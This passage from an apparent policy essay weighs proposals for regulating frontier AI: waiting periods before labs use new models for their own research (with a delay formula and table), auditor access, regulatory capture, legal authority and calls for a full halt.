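Like Anthropic's 14-day rule, the proposed wait is a deployment control that slows training, because researchers have to use an older, less capable assistant. The Straits Times reports that Amodei said the 14 days could become longer. His proposed law would let a qualified agency substantially extend its wait of 60 to 90 days.

Suppose that research goes s times as fast with the new model as with its predecessor. If the wait is shorter than the time needed to build the next model, it causes a delay of

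delay = wait × (1 − 1/s).

The table assumes that s is 1.5 and that each generation takes 120 days when the newest model helps. The last row is the AI Futures Project's version, offered as an alternative to compute shares, in which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. Researchers would then often be two models behind, so the last row adds up the lost speed generation by generation.

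| Wait | Average delay per generation | Delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 4 months |
| 90 days | 30 days | 6 months |
| Nine months | 87 days | 17 months |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that Anthropic's rule would gain 84 days, 14 for each of six generations, and calls the offer inadequate. He assumes no progress during the wait. If researchers keep working with the previous model, the rule gains even less time than he says.

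The delay is longer the more AI speeds up research. If each new model tripled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set it back 60 days instead of 30. The AI Futures Project uses this as one of its arguments for a nine-month rule. People who doubt that AI will soon build better AI can accept the rule because, if they are right, it will cause little delay. The public would also usually get a model before its developer could use it for research. Developers now get to use their models first, so this change would reduce their private advantage.

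A law would have to define which work has to wait. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it would count as self-improvement if a coding agent improved a training pipeline, or ran experiments and picked the best results. Amodei sees self-improvement as a spectrum, with routine coding at one end and models that build their successors unaided at the other. With a waiting period, regulators don't have to ban any point on that spectrum, but they still have to separate capability research from everything else and decide when training ends, which is hard if a company keeps adjusting a model it already uses.

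Anthropic currently decides all this itself. Its rule exempts alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company checks whether it keeps to the 14 days or sees a record of which jobs used the new model. An embedded evaluator could check both if the company let the evaluator see the records.

### Audits without force

Zvi likes the principles of risk assessment and auditing but doubts that they would change what companies do. The leading developers already test their models and let outsiders test them. He can't see how a law could specify a risk report that Meta, xAI or even Anthropic would find hard to game if it wanted to. He notes that Anthropic has already written a safety framework to comply with California's law, separate from the policy it actually uses.

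Under Amodei's plan, regulators could block a model after a bad result. That power is much more useful than a report, but it depends on officials being willing to use it against some of the country's most valuable companies.

A more immediate problem is evaluators' access to the companies. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised them employee-like access, but Zvi reports that they are getting less, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post notes that a company can also withdraw voluntary access just when an audit threatens to slow its training. Another replies that banking solved this problem long ago by giving examiners a legal right to enter, even unannounced. Amodei suggests the same model for his proposed law, which would make it harder for companies, including his own, to restrict evaluators' access.

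### Who would the rules protect?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Tech Trenches argues similarly, and in more detail, that a company that has just sold $81 billion of shares can afford audits, evaluators and waiting periods much more easily than a smaller laboratory trying to catch up.

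Albergotti thinks Clark and Amodei are sincere, but sincerely proposed rules can still favor incumbents. Limiting which companies the rules cover can reduce that problem. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. The bill would require continuous outside assessment only of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, so a start-up would be exempt. Amuse on X still worries that growing companies will have to queue for assessors if the government licenses only a few.

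Anthropic's lobbying suggests a different kind of capture, in which the company gets rules too weak to restrain it. Tech Trenches reports that in October Anthropic was promoting a draft bill that would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden state rules on outside evaluation and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that he agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but will judge Anthropic by what it does in Congress.

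Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with it. He has also promised to make passing the five principles one of his main priorities. These positions contradict the October draft, so Anthropic's response to the next strong bill will be a fair test of whether it acts on them.

### Missing legal authority

The AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could already require companies to slow down. A reader of the post replied that no existing statute mentions compute shares, training runs or capability limits. The government might try emergency economic powers, but the Supreme Court has refused to let the president use them for peacetime tariffs. It might also try the Defense Production Act, but Congress designed that law to increase factory production, not to restrict data centres. The reader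 estimated that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years.

Another reader answered that Congress can pass a bill within days in an emergency, as it did after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and that the government has already told AI companies what to do without clear authority. Both points are true, but Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, explain why improvised powers are a poor basis for regulation. Within weeks, informal negotiations ended both the June export controls on Anthropic's models and a limit that the White House had reportedly pressed OpenAI to put on a release. Companies can't plan around decisions made this way, and the public can't easily examine them.

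The FRONTIER Act would provide some of the missing authority. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power is narrower than the one Amodei wants.

Passing anything stronger will be difficult. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. They would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. To override a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding rules on AI, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have a better chance, including requirements to secure model weights, protect whistleblowers, report incidents and have a way to shut models down.

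### Calls for a full halt

Some critics think no combination of shares, audits and waits is enough. Representative Ro Khanna replied to Amodei's September essay by calling for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Senator Sanders's bill, announced with Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules, Common Dreams reports. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

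Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop at once, whatever its competitors do. Lifland wants a halt mainly to allow time to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

Amodei replies that the benefits of AI are great, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. This last reason is weaker against a short halt than against a long one. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies depend heavily on American models and methods. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American compute would use up part of America's lead, but probably not all of it. It adds that holding back new models would leave Chinese companies with less to learn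 from, so a government could delay releases to recover some of the lead it lost by limiting training.

Amodei's other two reasons would apply even if China stopped. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, since critics can't tell whether he objects to pausing at all or only to pausing alone.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that even a slowdown would do more good than harm. They would first decide which levels of automated research pose severe risks. If a company passed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want governments to prepare now because the plan would be impossible otherwise. The AI Futures Project recommends trying out a 5% to 20% safety share and choosing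 auditors in advance. This preparation would also help a government that later decided on a full halt, since it would need people who could tell whether a company's chips were still training.
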